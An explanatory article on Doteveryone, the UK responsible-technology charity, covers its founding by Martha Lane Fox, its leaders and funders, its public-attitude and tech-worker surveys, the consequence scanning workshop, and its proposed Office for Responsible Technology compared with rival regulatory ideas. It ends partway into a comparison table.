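# Doteveryone, the UK responsible-technology think tank, 2015–2020: its leaders, proposals and influence

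## How Doteveryone was founded, and who led it

Doteveryone was a London charity and think tank that studied how digital technology was changing British society and pressed companies and government to handle it better. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, proposed it in a televised lecture in March 2015. On 28 May 2020, a notice on its website, *Five years fighting for better tech, for everyone*, announced the end of its work. The team was small, with sixteen people, including an intern, listed in its *2018/19 Annual Review* (2019). Doteveryone is known mainly for its surveys of British public opinion about the internet; for consequence scanning, a workshop method in which a product team lists the intended and unintended effects of what it is building; and for its 2018 proposal for an Office for Responsible Technology, an independent public body to support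 regulators.

Doteveryone's work centred on "responsible technology", by which it meant technology that works in the interests of the individual and the public, guards against harm, and rests on a fair and transparent exchange of value with the people who use it. *Introducing the three Cs of Responsible Technology* sets out a working version for product teams. Under "context", a team looks beyond the individual user to the effects on institutions, communities and relationships, decides on the trade-offs and explains them to the people affected. Under "contribution", it works out who adds value to the product, including people who supply information, and makes that clear to them. The definition sets no threshold, so two people could disagree about whether the same app meets it.

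### The Dimbleby Lecture and its critics

The Richard Dimbleby Lecture is a BBC address in memory of the broadcaster, and has run nearly every year since 1972. Lane Fox gave it on 30 March 2015 from the Science Museum in London. She had co-founded the travel site lastminute.com and, in 2009, become the government's "digital inclusion champion". She also chaired Go ON UK, a charity that taught people to use the internet.

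In *Dot Everyone*, Lane Fox argued that the internet's values had always come out of a dialogue between private companies and public bodies, but that the public side had grown too weak. She said large commercial platforms dominated debate on everything from online privacy to the building of smart cities. She wanted a new national institution to restore the balance, and gave it three priorities.

Lane Fox's first priority was education, for the powerful as well as the excluded. Some 10 million adults lacked basic digital skills, but legislators also needed to understand what the internet could do for public services, and having a Twitter account was not enough. Her second priority was women in technology. UKTN's *Martha Lane Fox launches Change.org petition for a digital public space* reports her figures, which put women at around 14% of the digital sector and 24% of Parliament. She linked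 this to the products, pointing out that Apple had launched its health software with no way to record periods. Her last priority was ethics, and her examples were internet-connected home appliances, children's rights online and the acceptable use of drones.

The form of the new body was less settled. Before the lecture, Lane Fox described it as "a neutral, trusted intermediary" in an interview reported by ITPro's *Martha Lane Fox*. In the lecture she spoke of an independent organisation that would take its agenda from the public and would prototype services as well as write reports. But she also wanted it to have "some hard levers", meaning a government mandate to take certain actions, according to The Independent's *Free the internet from commercial interests, says Martha Lane Fox* (2015). A body with powers to compel would need a quite different legal foundation from an intermediary that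 depends on trust.

Many listeners liked the idea. The journalism professor Richard Sambrook, in *Dot Everyone*, found Lane Fox's case for a new public institution compelling. The education-technology writer Donald Clark (2015), in *Martha Lane Fox's Dimbleby idea*, thought an institution was the wrong remedy and complained that the British answer every problem with one. Such bodies, he argued, hire expensive staff and take offices in London. When their first funding runs out, membership fees cannot replace it because the internet gives away what members used to pay for, and the institution then works for its own survival. Clark also objected that the internet has no borders, so international regulation was "the real battleground", and that Lane Fox had left out net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. He asked what problem more women in technology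 would solve, and doubted that Lane Fox should lead the effort because he thought she had achieved little as digital champion.

These objections vary in strength. Lane Fox had already answered the one about women by pointing to the health software and suggesting that platforms with more women in senior posts would have done more to stop abuse. The evidence on borders is mixed. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, was the kind of international rule Clark had in mind, but in 2019 the British government set out its own plans for regulating online harms. Clark's prediction about money is easier to check because the charity published its accounts.

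Cameron Neylon, in *everyone or .science?*, raised the national question more sympathetically. Neylon, who worked on shared infrastructure for researchers, said the lecture excited and inspired him. But he was bothered by the hope that Britain would write frameworks for the online world as widely adopted as its parliamentary model. He found something "almost neo-colonial" in this, and asked why British values should lead now when the record of exporting them was so mixed. He admitted that his own principles, written for the research community, shut people out too. He proposed having many such institutions, in different countries and fields, competing and talking to one another, which is not an argument against founding Dot Everyone.

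### From public institution to charity

Lane Fox followed the lecture with a Change.org petition asking the Prime Minister to set up the institution, and more than 10,600 people signed it. The result was a charity. On 2 December 2015 she became director of a new private company called Doteveryone, and in April 2016 the venture merged with Go ON UK.

Go ON UK had replaced an earlier campaign, Race Online 2012. The Government Digital Service's *Race Online 2012 hands the baton to Go ON UK* (2012) describes a move from getting people online to making sure that every person, organisation and community could benefit from the internet. Age UK London's *Past Projects* (2015) lists the ten large organisations that formed the partnership as Age UK, Argos, the BBC, the Big Lottery Fund, E.ON, EE, Lloyds Banking Group, the Post Office, Sage and TalkTalk. Rachel Neaman was Go ON UK's chief executive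 at the time of the merger, according to Computer Weekly's *The 50 Most Influential Women in UK Tech 2017* (2017).

Companies House, the UK's register of companies, lists two dissolved companies named simply Doteveryone. One was the skills charity, which changed its name twice (Companies House, *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE (06960661)*). Companies House's *Martha LANE FOX* dates her directorship of this company to July 2009, almost six years before the lecture. The other, formed in December 2015, was non-trading and lasted eighteen months (Companies House, *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE (09899322)*). The name was also used by two subsidiaries, a trading arm (Companies House, *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE TRADING CIC (07847386)*) and a consultancy company set up a few months before the closure (Companies House, *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE SERVICES LIMITED (12448039)*).

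| Company | Earlier names | Incorporated | Dissolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doteveryone (06960661) | Digital Inclusion Limited, to February 2012; Go ON UK Limited, to 24 October 2017 | 13 July 2009 | 2 November 2021 |
| Doteveryone (09899322) | None | 2 December 2015 | 30 May 2017 |
| Doteveryone Trading CIC (07847386) | Go ON UK (Trading), to April 2018 | 14 November 2011 | 30 November 2021 |
| Doteveryone Services Limited (12448039) | – | 6 February 2020 | 23 March 2021 |

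Legally, the older body survived the merger and the newer one was dissolved. Doteveryone's website footer lists charity number 1146972 alongside the 2009 company's number. That company took the name Doteveryone about five months after the newer one dissolved, presumably because the name had become free. In effect, the think tank became part of an existing charity and inherited its programmes and some of its backers. The BBC, Lloyds and Sage, which had backed the older charity, all later funded Doteveryone.

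In May 2018, Lane Fox told the petition's signatories in *3 years on and lots has happened* (2018) that the public institution they had asked for now existed. This overstated what had been created. As a charity, Doteveryone could publish research, advise and build prototypes, all of which she had wanted, but it could not compel anyone to act, and the stronger powers in the original plan had been dropped. Five months later, Doteveryone called for a separate public body, the Office for Responsible Technology.

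### The succession of leaders

Lane Fox, the founder, stayed on as executive chair until Doteveryone closed. Under her, the charity had three chief executives, two of them interim, and published accounts disagree about when they served.

Russell Davies, whom Rachel Coldicutt later called "our first CEO", led Doteveryone as interim chief executive. Lane Fox (2016) announced in *A new CEO for Doteveryone* on 6 October 2016 that he would leave the role at the end of the year. She credited him with cutting the organisation's aims down to a few core projects and working out how to structure it. In *Growing the team*, Coldicutt (2016) wrote that staff were then teaching basic skills in the London boroughs of Croydon and Lewisham, mentoring members of Parliament, and studying how the National Health Service could improve end-of-life care for older people. Davies remained an adviser and joined the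 advertising agency BETC London in January 2017, as Adweek's *BETC London Names Russell Davies as Chief Strategy Officer* reported.

Coldicutt, who had earlier run digital media at the Royal Opera House, became chief executive on 1 November 2016. Some biographies say she held the post from 2015, but they probably include her time as Doteveryone's director of products and services. She also wrote in 2019 that she was leaving "after four years", which makes the two jobs easy to confuse. Lane Fox's announcement is better evidence for the date because it was made at the time of the appointment.

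The largest change of direction came in Coldicutt's first months. The merged charity had continued Go ON UK's campaign, and on the day Lane Fox announced the new chief executive, Neaman (2016), in *Government recognises importance of digital skills*, was still arguing that basic digital skills should rank alongside literacy and numeracy. Four months later, Doteveryone's *We’re handing our Basic Digital Skills work to the Tech Partnership* (2017) announced the programme's transfer to a network of employers, with effect from 31 March 2017. By then the charity had designed the UK's framework for basic digital skills, run an annual survey of them and helped to train more than 6,300 people in Croydon and Lewisham. It said it was giving up the work because the need was now widely recognised, though by its own count more than 12 million adults still lacked the skills.

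Doteveryone turned instead to digital understanding and the conduct of technology companies. Digital understanding meant grasping what using the internet implies and being able to question and shape how technology changes the world. Catherine Miller, who became Doteveryone's director of policy, was working on company conduct by 2017. In *What is responsible technology, anyway?*, she asked why coffee and tuna carried ethical labels and apps did not. She acknowledged that people cannot choose between an ethical and an unethical Facebook, and that shoppers have a rough idea how tuna reaches a sandwich but no idea how an app reaches their phone. Doteveryone tested the idea of a fair-trade mark for technology but dropped it because digital products keep changing after people buy them. It built tools for product teams instead.

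Ethics had become the main focus among the lecture's three priorities, while education continued in a changed form. The charity pursued the third, getting women into technology, mostly through smaller projects, such as an anthology of feminist science fiction, and through its own hiring. The New Statesman reported that 85% of its staff were women.

On 26 October 2016, shortly before she took over, Coldicutt advertised for a managing director, a part-time policy lead and three trustees. By 2019 the team included a managing director, a director of policy and a commercial director. In July 2019 she announced, in Doteveryone's advertisement for her successor, that she would leave at the end of the year. The next chief executive was to "mature Doteveryone to make more global change", raise funds and work with a growing board. The charity hoped to confirm an appointment by the end of September.

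Eight months after that deadline, Miller, the interim chief executive, was closing Doteveryone. She and Lane Fox signed its final report, *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone* (May 2020). During her year in charge, Doteveryone still published a new survey of public attitudes and a paper on how the public sector buys digital services. Her lasting decision, made with the board, was to hand the research to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute on data and AI, and the tools for product teams to the Open Data Institute, a non-profit.

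### Trustees, funders and independence

The final report names eight trustees over the charity's life: Lane Fox, Sabrina Clarke-Okwubanego, Mel Exon, Dido Harding, Sarah Hunter, Richard Lackmann, James Wise and Tom Wright. They came largely from business. Wise was a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, Exon had run advertising agencies, and Hunter was director of public policy at X, the research laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Harding, a businesswoman and peer, served from 2016 to May 2019. Wright, chief executive of the charity Guide Dogs, served from 2016 to October 2019, when three new trustees joined.

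In the year to March 2019 the charity had an income of £1,154,099. About two-thirds of it came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, which gave £374,156, and from the telecoms company BT and the software company Sage, which gave £200,000 each. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave £92,130 for a study of technology in social care. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was then drawing up the government's policy on online harms, gave about £103,500 for a survey of technology workers and for leadership training. The Wellcome Trust, the Greater London Authority, the mobile operators' trade body GSMA and others gave smaller amounts.

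Clark's forecast looks half right against these accounts. As he had expected, the charity depended on a few large givers. Grants and corporate donations brought in about 81% of its income, and it had overspent by £232,237 the year before. He had also expected survival to become the purpose, but the charity chose to close.

Doteveryone's *Support us* says that funders had "no influence over Doteveryone's priorities or policy positions". The claim about policy positions is believable, because the charity took money from BT and Google and still called for stronger oversight of technology companies. The claim about priorities is harder to accept, since about £446,000 of the 2018/19 income was restricted, meaning that the charity could spend it only on the purpose agreed with the funder. Google.org could have a say in whether the social care study happened without changing its findings. Government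 money also mattered more as the charity shrank. The Charity Commission's *DOTEVERYONE* puts income in the final year, to March 2021, at £217,962, and government grants and contracts supplied about two-fifths of it.

Doteveryone's funders included the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's advisory body on data and AI. This was the most awkward source of funding, because Doteveryone recommended giving the CDEI greater powers by expanding it into the proposed Office for Responsible Technology. But the CDEI is not among the funders for 2018/19, when Doteveryone made the proposal, so its money probably came later and can hardly have prompted the idea.

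## Public understanding and responsible practice in companies

### From digital skills to digital understanding

In 2017 Doteveryone turned to digital understanding, arguing that knowing how to use the internet was not enough. A person with digital skills can buy a plane ticket online, for example, but needs digital understanding to know that the seller may hold a record of their earlier searches and could use it to set the price.

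Lane Fox took this case to the House of Lords on 7 September 2017, in a debate on digital understanding "at all levels of United Kingdom society". Hansard's *Thursday 7th September 2017* (2017) records her telling peers that 91% of people in the UK could use the internet, but that only half of internet users could tell search results from adverts. Around two-thirds of people with digital skills could shop and bank online, she said, but a third of those made no checks before entering personal or financial details. She argued that skills were "tangible and teachable", whereas understanding took a lifetime and differed from person to person. She wanted a formal network of public organisations to build this understanding, and thought politicians needed it as much as anyone. In her view, a minister who did not understand how technology affected her brief was no more acceptable than one who did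 not understand her budget.

Lane Fox wrote in Doteveryone's *House of Lords does digital* that 35 speakers had to share 150 minutes. Some of the first to reply returned to the subject of skills. Lord Baker, a Conservative, said the country was short of 750,000 digital technicians while schools were squeezing computing out of the timetable. The Liberal Democrat Lord Storey pointed out that poor families may have no computer and no library nearby, which would make any amount of understanding "for nought". Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, agreed with Lane Fox that people wrongly equate skills with understanding. She thought digital understanding had to include both a grasp of how the internet currently works and a willingness to impose society's values on it.

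The House of Lords Library's *Digital Skills in the United Kingdom* (2017), a briefing for the debate, supported Lord Storey's point. It cited a Lloyds Bank estimate that 11.5 million people lacked basic digital skills. This seems to conflict with Lane Fox's figure of 91%, probably because she included people with only some of the skills, whom Lloyds counted as lacking them. Lane Fox said she wanted work on both skills and understanding, but her charity had just handed over its skills work.

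### The 2018 surveys

Doteveryone had little evidence on digital understanding, so it commissioned some. The research company BritainThinks ran focus groups with 32 people in Watford and Leeds in July 2017. It surveyed 2,038 people online in early December, and then phoned 500 people who used the internet once a week at most. The BBC paid for the work through its partnership with Doteveryone, which published the results in 2018 as two reports with the same main title, one on attitudes and one on understanding.

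Doteveryone's attitudes report, *People, Power and Technology* (2018), found that people viewed the internet's effect on their own lives more favourably than its effect on society. In total, 82% of respondents said it had made life a little or a lot better for people like them, while 56% saw a fairly or very positive impact on society. The report opens with only the most enthusiastic answers, 50% for "a lot better" and 12% for "very positive", which makes the gap 38 percentage points instead of 26. The different wording of the two scales may also have affected the gap, since "a lot better" may be easier to say than "very positive". The negative answers still show a real difference, as 20% thought the internet had been bad for society and only 6% thought it had made their own lives worse.

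BritainThinks also asked people about four specific trade-offs, including a bank closing the local branch so that it can spend more on fighting fraud. Between 56% and 72% of respondents found each one unacceptable.

Knowledge of data collection was patchy. Around 70% of respondents knew that companies record what they buy, but only 17% realised that companies collect what other people share about them. Almost a quarter had no idea how online services make money. When asked who should enforce fair treatment by online companies, 66% said government, 61% said the companies themselves and 60% wanted a new independent body. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so the 60% figure does not show that they preferred a new body to stronger powers for existing regulators. Doteveryone took the figure as support for a single place where people could turn for help, and used this in its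 case for an Office for Responsible Technology.

The second report, *People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Coldicutt and Kitcher, 2018), presents a model of digital understanding with three levels. The model covers four roles, and a person can reach a different level in each. In the role of an individual, an "aware" person has noticed that other people see different adverts, a "discovering" person connects those adverts to their own behaviour and looks for ways to deal with them, and a "questioning" person reduces the tracking behind them. The levels overlap, so the rows below do not add up to 100%.

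| Role | Aware | Discovering | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 70% | 20% | 6% |
| Consumer | 57% | 16% | 0% |
| Worker | 57% | 47% | 3% |
| Member of society | 65% | 47% | 1% |

The scores partly reflect what people do and what has happened to them. The items for a "questioning" consumer include using tools to get round price discrimination, but a person might understand price discrimination and not bother to use them. Miller and colleagues also listed it as a "blindspot" that 47% had not noticed prices changing when they repeated a search, though some of these people may never have encountered the practice.

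Miller and colleagues did not hold the public to blame for the low scores. They thought it was mainly up to companies to make products understandable and up to government to set standards that force them to. This was already a change from the Lords debate, where Lane Fox had mostly talked about educating people.

### What had changed by 2020

*Introducing People, Power and Technology* (2020) explains that Doteveryone repeated its survey because the public had since learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook data, and the EU's data protection regulation had come into force. BritainThinks surveyed more than 2,000 people online between 25 February and 1 March 2020, then held video focus groups with 30 people on 24 and 25 March, in the first days of the Covid-19 lockdown.

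*People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Kitcher and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of respondents who said the internet had made life a lot better for people like them had fallen from 50% to 38%. The total who said it had made life better hardly changed, at 81%, and 58% now saw a positive effect on society. The change of method probably does not explain the fall, because the 2020 survey left out people who barely use the internet, which should have raised the figure.

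The findings on understanding are harder to compare. Miller and colleagues reported a "significant increase" in awareness of how companies use personal information: 79% knew that it helps to target adverts, against 70% in 2018. But they noted in a footnote that they had structured the question differently and that the two years "cannot be directly compared". Awareness may well have grown after two years of news coverage, but we cannot tell from these surveys by how much.

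People felt no more in control than before. In both years, 47% said they had no choice but to sign up to services despite their concerns. In 2020, 26% said they had reported a problem online and nothing had happened. Miller and colleagues' explanation was that people need an opportunity and a motive to act as well as knowledge, and that default settings and laborious privacy menus remove the opportunity and the motive. This is a sensible explanation, and a reason to doubt that educating the public would do much by itself. Only 19% thought technology companies designed products with their best interests in mind, and 58% said the sector had too little regulation.

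### What technology workers said

Doteveryone also had the polling company Ipsos MORI survey the people who build these products. It questioned 1,010 UK technology workers through an online panel between 25 February and 6 March 2019. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reported that 28% had seen a decision at work about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Of those, 18% had left the company as a result.

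Together, the two percentages mean that about 5% of all technology workers had left over such a decision. This matches the raw counts, in which 287 people had seen one and 53 had left. Among AI workers the percentages were 59% and 27%, so about 16%, or one in six, had left.

The AI figure is much less certain. Neither Miller and Coldicutt nor the technical note in Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey* gave the number of AI workers in the sample. Ipsos set no minimum for AI workers, letting the mix of roles fall "out naturally". Only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job for this reason, so the AI group had at most about 330 people and may have been far smaller. If it had 100, "one in six" would mean 16 people, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

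Doteveryone also overstated the finding. In *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things*, it said the 59% had "experience of working on products that they felt might be harmful", but Ipsos had asked about decisions on the design, creation or marketing of a technology. Someone who disliked one advertising campaign for a harmless product could have answered yes.

Of the workers who reported a concern, 79% said it was satisfactorily resolved, as did 93% of those in AI. This is hard to reconcile with more than a quarter of concerned AI workers leaving. Some may have left without reporting their concern, or the answers may refer to different incidents. Workers may also have been satisfied with an explanation even if the product did not change.

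The survey is good evidence that many workers had been uneasy about something their employer did, but it cannot show that the products were harmful or that companies fixed them. It also does not give a yearly rate of departures, because the question set no time limit. This weakens the business case Doteveryone built on the survey, which put the cost of each lost worker at £30,000.

The workers surveyed ranked anticipating a product's effects on people and society as the lowest priority in their jobs. When they did consider these effects, they mostly relied on their own moral judgement, conversations with colleagues and internet searches. Some 63% wanted more opportunity to assess the effects of their products, and 78% wanted practical methods and resources for doing so.

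### The abandoned trust mark

Doteveryone's first idea for changing companies was a fair-trade mark for technology. Laura James, an associate of the charity, described it in *Why we haven't made a trustmark for technology*. A conventional mark certifies a product against a fixed checklist, but a checklist for fitness trackers would be no use for a dating app. Doteveryone therefore designed a mark based on values. A company would publish evidence of its practices in an open online repository and update the evidence as the product changed, so that consumer groups could check it.

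Doteveryone's *Exploring a Trustworthy Tech System* (2018) records that the charity tried this out in late 2017 with seven start-ups, all with a social purpose. The two-month trial covered ten aspects of responsible technology. To the charity's surprise, companies that already took ethics seriously found the framework very useful for spotting what they could do better. Producing the public evidence was the hardest part, because it took time that small companies did not have and touched on commercial secrets.

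James gave several reasons for stopping there. A credible mark would have needed years of investment and a large organisation to enforce it. Few customers were choosing products on ethical grounds, and many earlier privacy labels had failed. She and her colleague Hannah Kitcher later made the same case in a book chapter, *We're Not Yet Ready for a Trustmark for Technology*.

The trial covered only seven willing start-ups, so it is little guide to how a large platform would have behaved. But if committed companies struggled to produce the evidence, reluctant ones were very unlikely to have volunteered. Doteveryone kept the part that had worked, cutting the framework from ten areas to three, and built TechTransformed, a set of free tools for product teams.

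### How consequence scanning works

The best known of these tools is the consequence scanning workshop, which Doteveryone released in 2019 for "agile" teams, those that build software in short, repeated cycles. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* advises teams to run it when first conceiving a product, when planning its development and when creating each new feature. Teams answer three questions: what intended and unintended consequences the product or feature could have, which good ones they want to focus on, and which ones they want to mitigate.

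The kit includes a one-page plan, Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*. For example, a council could use the plan if it wanted an AI model to read tenants' repair requests and rank them by urgency.

1. The facilitator explains the purpose of the session and puts up the intended consequences. Dangerous faults should reach an engineer sooner, and staff should spend less time sorting messages.
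2. Everyone considers the first question alone and in silence, and writes down other possible consequences.
3. They post their notes and group similar ones. Several people may have worried that the model will rank a tenant too low if they write poor English or play down a problem.
4. A second silent round lets people add ideas prompted by what they have just read. Someone suggests that tenants will learn to exaggerate.
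5. The team sorts the notes into things it can act on, influence or only monitor. It can act on the language problem by testing the model on badly written messages. It can influence how the model's supplier stores tenants' data, through the contract. It can only watch for exaggeration.
6. The facilitator asks the second and third questions, and everyone votes at once by sticking dots on the notes.
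7. The team discusses what the consequences it can act on mean for the product, looks for quick fixes and gives each task to a named person. A developer takes on the language test, which goes on the team's ordinary list of work.

The facilitator then thanks everyone and closes the session.

The silent rounds are useful because they stop the most senior person from setting the agenda. The dot voting is weaker because it reflects what the people in the room care about, so a severe harm to a few tenants could get fewer votes than a minor nuisance that everybody recognises. To address this, Doteveryone recommended in Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019) that companies also invite people from security, marketing, customer service and policy, and have researchers and designers speak for users. Almost all of these people would still work for the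 company, and the tenants themselves would not take part.

### Who uses it, and whether it works

Organisations continued to use and teach consequence scanning after Doteveryone closed. When the Open Data Institute took over the charity's tools, it announced plans to offer training in the method. Salesforce, the American business software company, teaches it in an online module, *Plan a consequence scanning workshop*. The civic technology charity mySociety came to it through Connected Places Catapult, an innovation body that had made its own version. In *What is consequence scanning?*, mySociety explains that it was adapting a tool for pinning reports to a map to cover issues about people, where a mistake could do more damage. Sam Brown, who created the method at Doteveryone, went on teaching it through a company called Consequential, according to the Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning*.

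Users of consequence scanning tend to like it. A British government team wrote in *Consequence scanning how to mitigate risks in your service* (2023) that the exercise had helped it clearly identify the risks of opening its product to everyone, though it could not remove them all. In Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Making Waves*, published about three months after the launch, the head of a start-up said the exercise had helped his team deliver better services. Doteveryone was then collecting feedback for a second version, due that autumn. Five years later, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) still cited version 1 of the manual.

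None of this shows whether teams that hold the workshop release less harmful products than teams that do not. No study appears to have tested that, including in 2025 and 2026. The nearest evidence concerns a different tool. *BLIP* (2024) describes an online catalogue of harms that digital technologies have caused. Computer science researchers who used it thought of more undesirable consequences, and more varied ones, than they did from their own knowledge or an online search. In a second study, six researchers each found several consequences that applied to their own projects, in less than 15 minutes on average.

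This matters for consequence scanning because its first silent round draws on what participants already know. The kit includes case studies and prompt cards, and the *BLIP* results suggest that teams should use them. But even if a team lists more possible harms, someone still has to decide to spend money on addressing them.

### Workshops and commercial incentives

A consequence scanning workshop takes an afternoon, but acting on the results could mean delaying a launch or giving up a profitable feature. The method doesn't oblige a company to act on what the team found, or to publish it. Miller and Coldicutt reported that technology workers most often named their company's focus on revenue and growth as the greatest barrier to responsible practice. It was chosen by 15% of all workers, 23% of those in AI and 30% of those who had left a job over a harmful decision. Only 2% thought a voluntary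 commitment, such as a Hippocratic oath for technologists, would be the most effective safeguard. The largest group chose government regulation, though AI workers put company policies first.

Doteveryone accepted much of this. James wrote that responsible technology had to become standard practice in business, part of policymaking and something that society expects, and the charity worked on all three. The combination makes sense because regulators are slow to write rules for products that do not exist yet, and a workshop can catch a problem while the design is still easy to change. A workshop may be enough when the problem is an oversight, as with the badly written repair requests. But if the harm is what makes the product profitable, the team probably knows about it already, and only an outside body can make the company stop.

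## The proposed Office for Responsible Technology and its rivals

By 2018 Doteveryone wanted a public body that could hold technology companies to account. It first proposed an independent internet regulator. Five months later it replaced this proposal with one for an Office for Responsible Technology, which would mainly support Britain's existing regulators. The government did not create either body.

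### From internet regulator to Office

*Regulating for Responsible Technology* (Ohrvik-Stott and Miller, 2018), a green paper published for consultation in May 2018, set out the first plan. It argued that British regulators reacted too late, paid little attention to how companies designed products, and neglected harms to society as a whole. The Electoral Commission, for example, reported on campaign finance only after an election was over. Some practices also fell between two regulators. Neither the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry funds, nor the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was looking directly at adverts targeted using personal data.

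The new regulator would audit how companies designed their products and assess the likely effects on society early on. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller also considered borrowing from environmental law the "stop notice", which halts an activity until the operator has shown that it is safe. Under such a notice, a company might have had to stop using an algorithm until it had been tested for bias.

Doteveryone held a public consultation in June and conducted 48 interviews over the whole project with regulators, lawyers, campaigners, technologists and others. Its *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology* explains that by October it had decided one regulator for the whole internet "couldn't work". Digital technology had reached every sector, so every regulator had to deal with it, and a single internet regulator would have had to regulate almost everything.

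Doteveryone called this "a significant departure", but much of the green paper remained. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller had already accepted that no regulator could secure accountability alone, and had given the new body the jobs of looking ahead, informing the public and acting as an ombudsman. The main change was that the Office would help other regulators examine technology and do less of the examining itself.

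### What the Office would have done

The Office's three functions were to empower regulators, inform the public and policymakers, and help people obtain redress. Ohrvik-Stott described them in Doteveryone's series of posts *The Office for Responsible Technology*.

To empower regulators, the Office would have found gaps in their powers, lent them expertise and helped them anticipate new technology. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had pointed out that nobody regulated content on social media, but it could not do so without Parliament's approval. The Office would have reviewed Ofcom's powers and published a recommendation to Parliament. It would also have kept a team of specialists in fields such as algorithm testing and security, because few of Britain's 90 or so regulators could afford their own.

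In 2018, parents could read both that screen time was like cocaine and that it was good for children. To inform people on such questions, the Office would have gathered existing studies, commissioned research where there were too few, and published clear guidance. Doteveryone wanted it to have the legal power to make companies hand over the information it needed.

Redress was the proposed Office's most ambitious function. *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, a commentary by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, quotes an example from the October report. Someone who suspected that a mortgage broker was charging them more because of their race would complain to the broker first. If that failed, they could go to the Office, which would assess how the broker had handled the dispute and audit the algorithm. The Office would also check companies' complaints handling twice a year, make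 them display a rating, and punish those that consistently failed. Industry would pay for the mediation, which would give companies a reason to settle disputes early.

It was unclear how many of these cases the Office would take itself. A few weeks after the report, Doteveryone suggested that the existing financial ombudsman could handle discrimination by mortgage algorithms, and that new ombudsmen might be needed only where none existed.

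Doteveryone estimated, based on similar bodies, that the Office would cost about £37 million a year to run. It said the benefits would repay this "a hundred times over", or £3.7 billion a year, but the launch post gives no calculation. The budget looks small for the task. Doteveryone cited an estimate that 45% of UK adults, roughly 23 million people, had experienced some form of online harm. If 1% of them had brought a dispute to the Office in a year, it would have had about £160 for each case, even if it had spent nothing on its other work. The industry's payments might have helped, but Doteveryone did not say how large they would be.

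Doteveryone wanted the government to create the Office by expanding the CDEI rather than starting from nothing. This would have given a new advisory body the power to demand information and penalise companies. The CDEI never took on this role, and the government divided its successor's work among several teams in January 2025, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

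### Enforcing existing law

*Regulating in a digital world*, the House of Lords Communications Committee's report of March 2019, includes Microsoft's argument that the internet's problems usually called for better enforcement of existing laws. There is a good case for this view, because fraud, discrimination and the misuse of personal data were already illegal and existing regulators knew their sectors. Lending and equality law would determine whether the mortgage broker had done wrong, whatever software it used. Open Rights Group made a similar point, and doubted that a body covering all technology could intervene effectively in such a case. New bodies are also slow to set up, as the Corsham Institute warned in Doteveryone's consultation.

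But regulators can enforce only existing laws, and they need staff who can investigate. Ofcom had no power over most social media content. The ICO could investigate Cambridge Analytica, but the whistleblower Christopher Wylie told MPs that its staff had asked him questions a database engineer would not have needed to ask. Better enforcement could therefore have helped the mortgage customer if the regulator had hired the right people, but it could not have closed the gap in social media regulation.

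### Self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation say the industry understands its own technology and can change its rules faster than Parliament can. Sally Sfeir-Tait, a lawyer who ran the data company RegulAItion, made this argument to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). She thought industries regulated themselves better under the right governance, because "everybody feels the pain and everybody feels the benefit". Baroness Buscombe, a committee member, gave advertising as an example, since advertisers who break the industry's rules lose money.

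Open Rights Group had a stronger argument, based on free expression. Platforms often ban speech that the law allows, so a state body that ruled on whether a platform had applied its own terms properly would be helping to restrict legal speech. A government could then press platforms to tighten their terms and leave the state body to enforce them. For social media, the group proposed considering self-regulation independent of both the state and the platforms. It still saw "a great deal of merit" in a body that advised regulators, so long as it did not also have to handle complaints.

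Doteveryone told the Lords that the existing form of self-regulation lacked democratic legitimacy, because the public had little say in what counted as harm. The advertising example is also weaker than it looks because, as Ohrvik-Stott and Miller noted, the ASA could not force a company to remove a misleading claim from its website and could only name the company publicly. Doteveryone had no comparable answer to Open Rights Group's objection that the October report had not addressed free expression. That objection applies to disputes about what people post, but has little bearing on a biased mortgage algorithm.

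### A duty of care for platforms

William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped to set up regulators, suggested a different approach in Doteveryone's consultation. Platforms would owe their users a duty of care, much as employers must protect their staff under health and safety law. He developed the idea with the law professor Lorna Woods for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, which published *Online harm reduction* (Woods 2019).

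Suppose a video site's recommendations were leading some teenagers to material about self-harm. Under a duty of care, the site would have to look for this risk, reduce it and show a regulator what it had done. The regulator would judge these precautions without having to rule on each video. It also would not matter whether the law classed the site as a publisher, a question that had held up the debate for years. The company could choose its own methods, so the law would not go out of date with each new product.

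The danger is that a cautious company will delete lawful posts to protect itself. Natasha Tusikov, an academic at York University, told Doteveryone that platforms often did this under pressure from governments. The duty was also much narrower than Doteveryone's plan, because it would have covered online platforms but not mortgages or software used by employers.

The government adopted the duty of care in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 and planned an independent regulator to enforce it. Doteveryone's *Responsible Regulation* says the charity's work "helped shape the direction of technology regulation", especially on online harms. Doteveryone helped publicise the duty of care, but the idea came from Perrin and Woods, and the Office was a different proposal.

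### The Digital Authority

In March 2019, a month before the White Paper, the House of Lords Communications Committee recommended a Digital Authority to coordinate regulators. More than a dozen regulators had some responsibility for the digital world, but none had complete oversight, according to the UK Parliament's *It's time to rein in big tech, says Lords committee*. The committee cited Doteveryone's proposal just before making its own. But the idea did not come from Doteveryone alone. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had also suggested a body to look out for new trends and help coordinate regulators.

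The committee gave the Authority ten functions, most of which resemble parts of the proposed Office. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021) lists the functions again.

| Task | Office for Responsible Technology | Digital Authority |
|---|---|---|
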